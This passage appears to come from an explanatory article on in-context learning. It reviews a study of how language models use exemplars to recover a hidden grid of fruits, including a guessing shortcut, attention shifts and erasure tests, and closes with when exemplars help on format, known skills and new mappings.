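The models partly learned a shortcut, which was to pick a fruit that had not yet appeared. The six pairs and the seventh fruit use up 13 of the grid's 16 fruits, so guessing among the remaining three is right a third of the time. When Matsutani and colleagues scrambled the walk in the test question, which destroys the information about the grid, the Qwen3 models scored nearly as well as before. The closed models did clearly worse, so they must have used the grid as well as the shortcut.

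The exemplars also changed how the models distributed attention within the test question. Matsutani and colleagues compared the attention weight on the question's walk with the weight on its six pairs, measured at the last token of the prompt. For the same question, the walk's share of this combined weight was higher in the middle and later layers with 16 exemplars than with none. Weighting by the value vectors gave the same result. Some of the shift could come from the longer prompt, since there was no comparison with irrelevant text, but measuring only the exemplars' share of the attention weight would miss this kind of influence.

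They argue that a model builds a map of the grid with or without exemplars, and that exemplars lead it to use the map. The grid was about equally easy to recover from the internal vectors in both cases, which supports the first claim. The evidence that exemplars lead the model to use the map is weaker. Erasing the grid information did more damage, relative to erasing random information, with 16 exemplars than with none. But in 7 of the 15 comparisons, erasing the grid did less damage with exemplars than without them, and the relative effect grew only because random erasure had become even less harmful.

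### Format, known skill and new mapping

Whether a recent model uses its exemplars depends largely on whether it can get the same information elsewhere. It uses them to infer the answer format if no instruction specifies one, though a one-line instruction often works as well. Exemplars now add little accuracy, and can reduce it, on skills the model already has, such as school arithmetic, though they may still change many individual answers. The model depends on exemplars to learn a new mapping from inputs to outputs, or to choose between mappings when only the exemplars show which one applies. This is as true of models from 2026 as of GPT-3.
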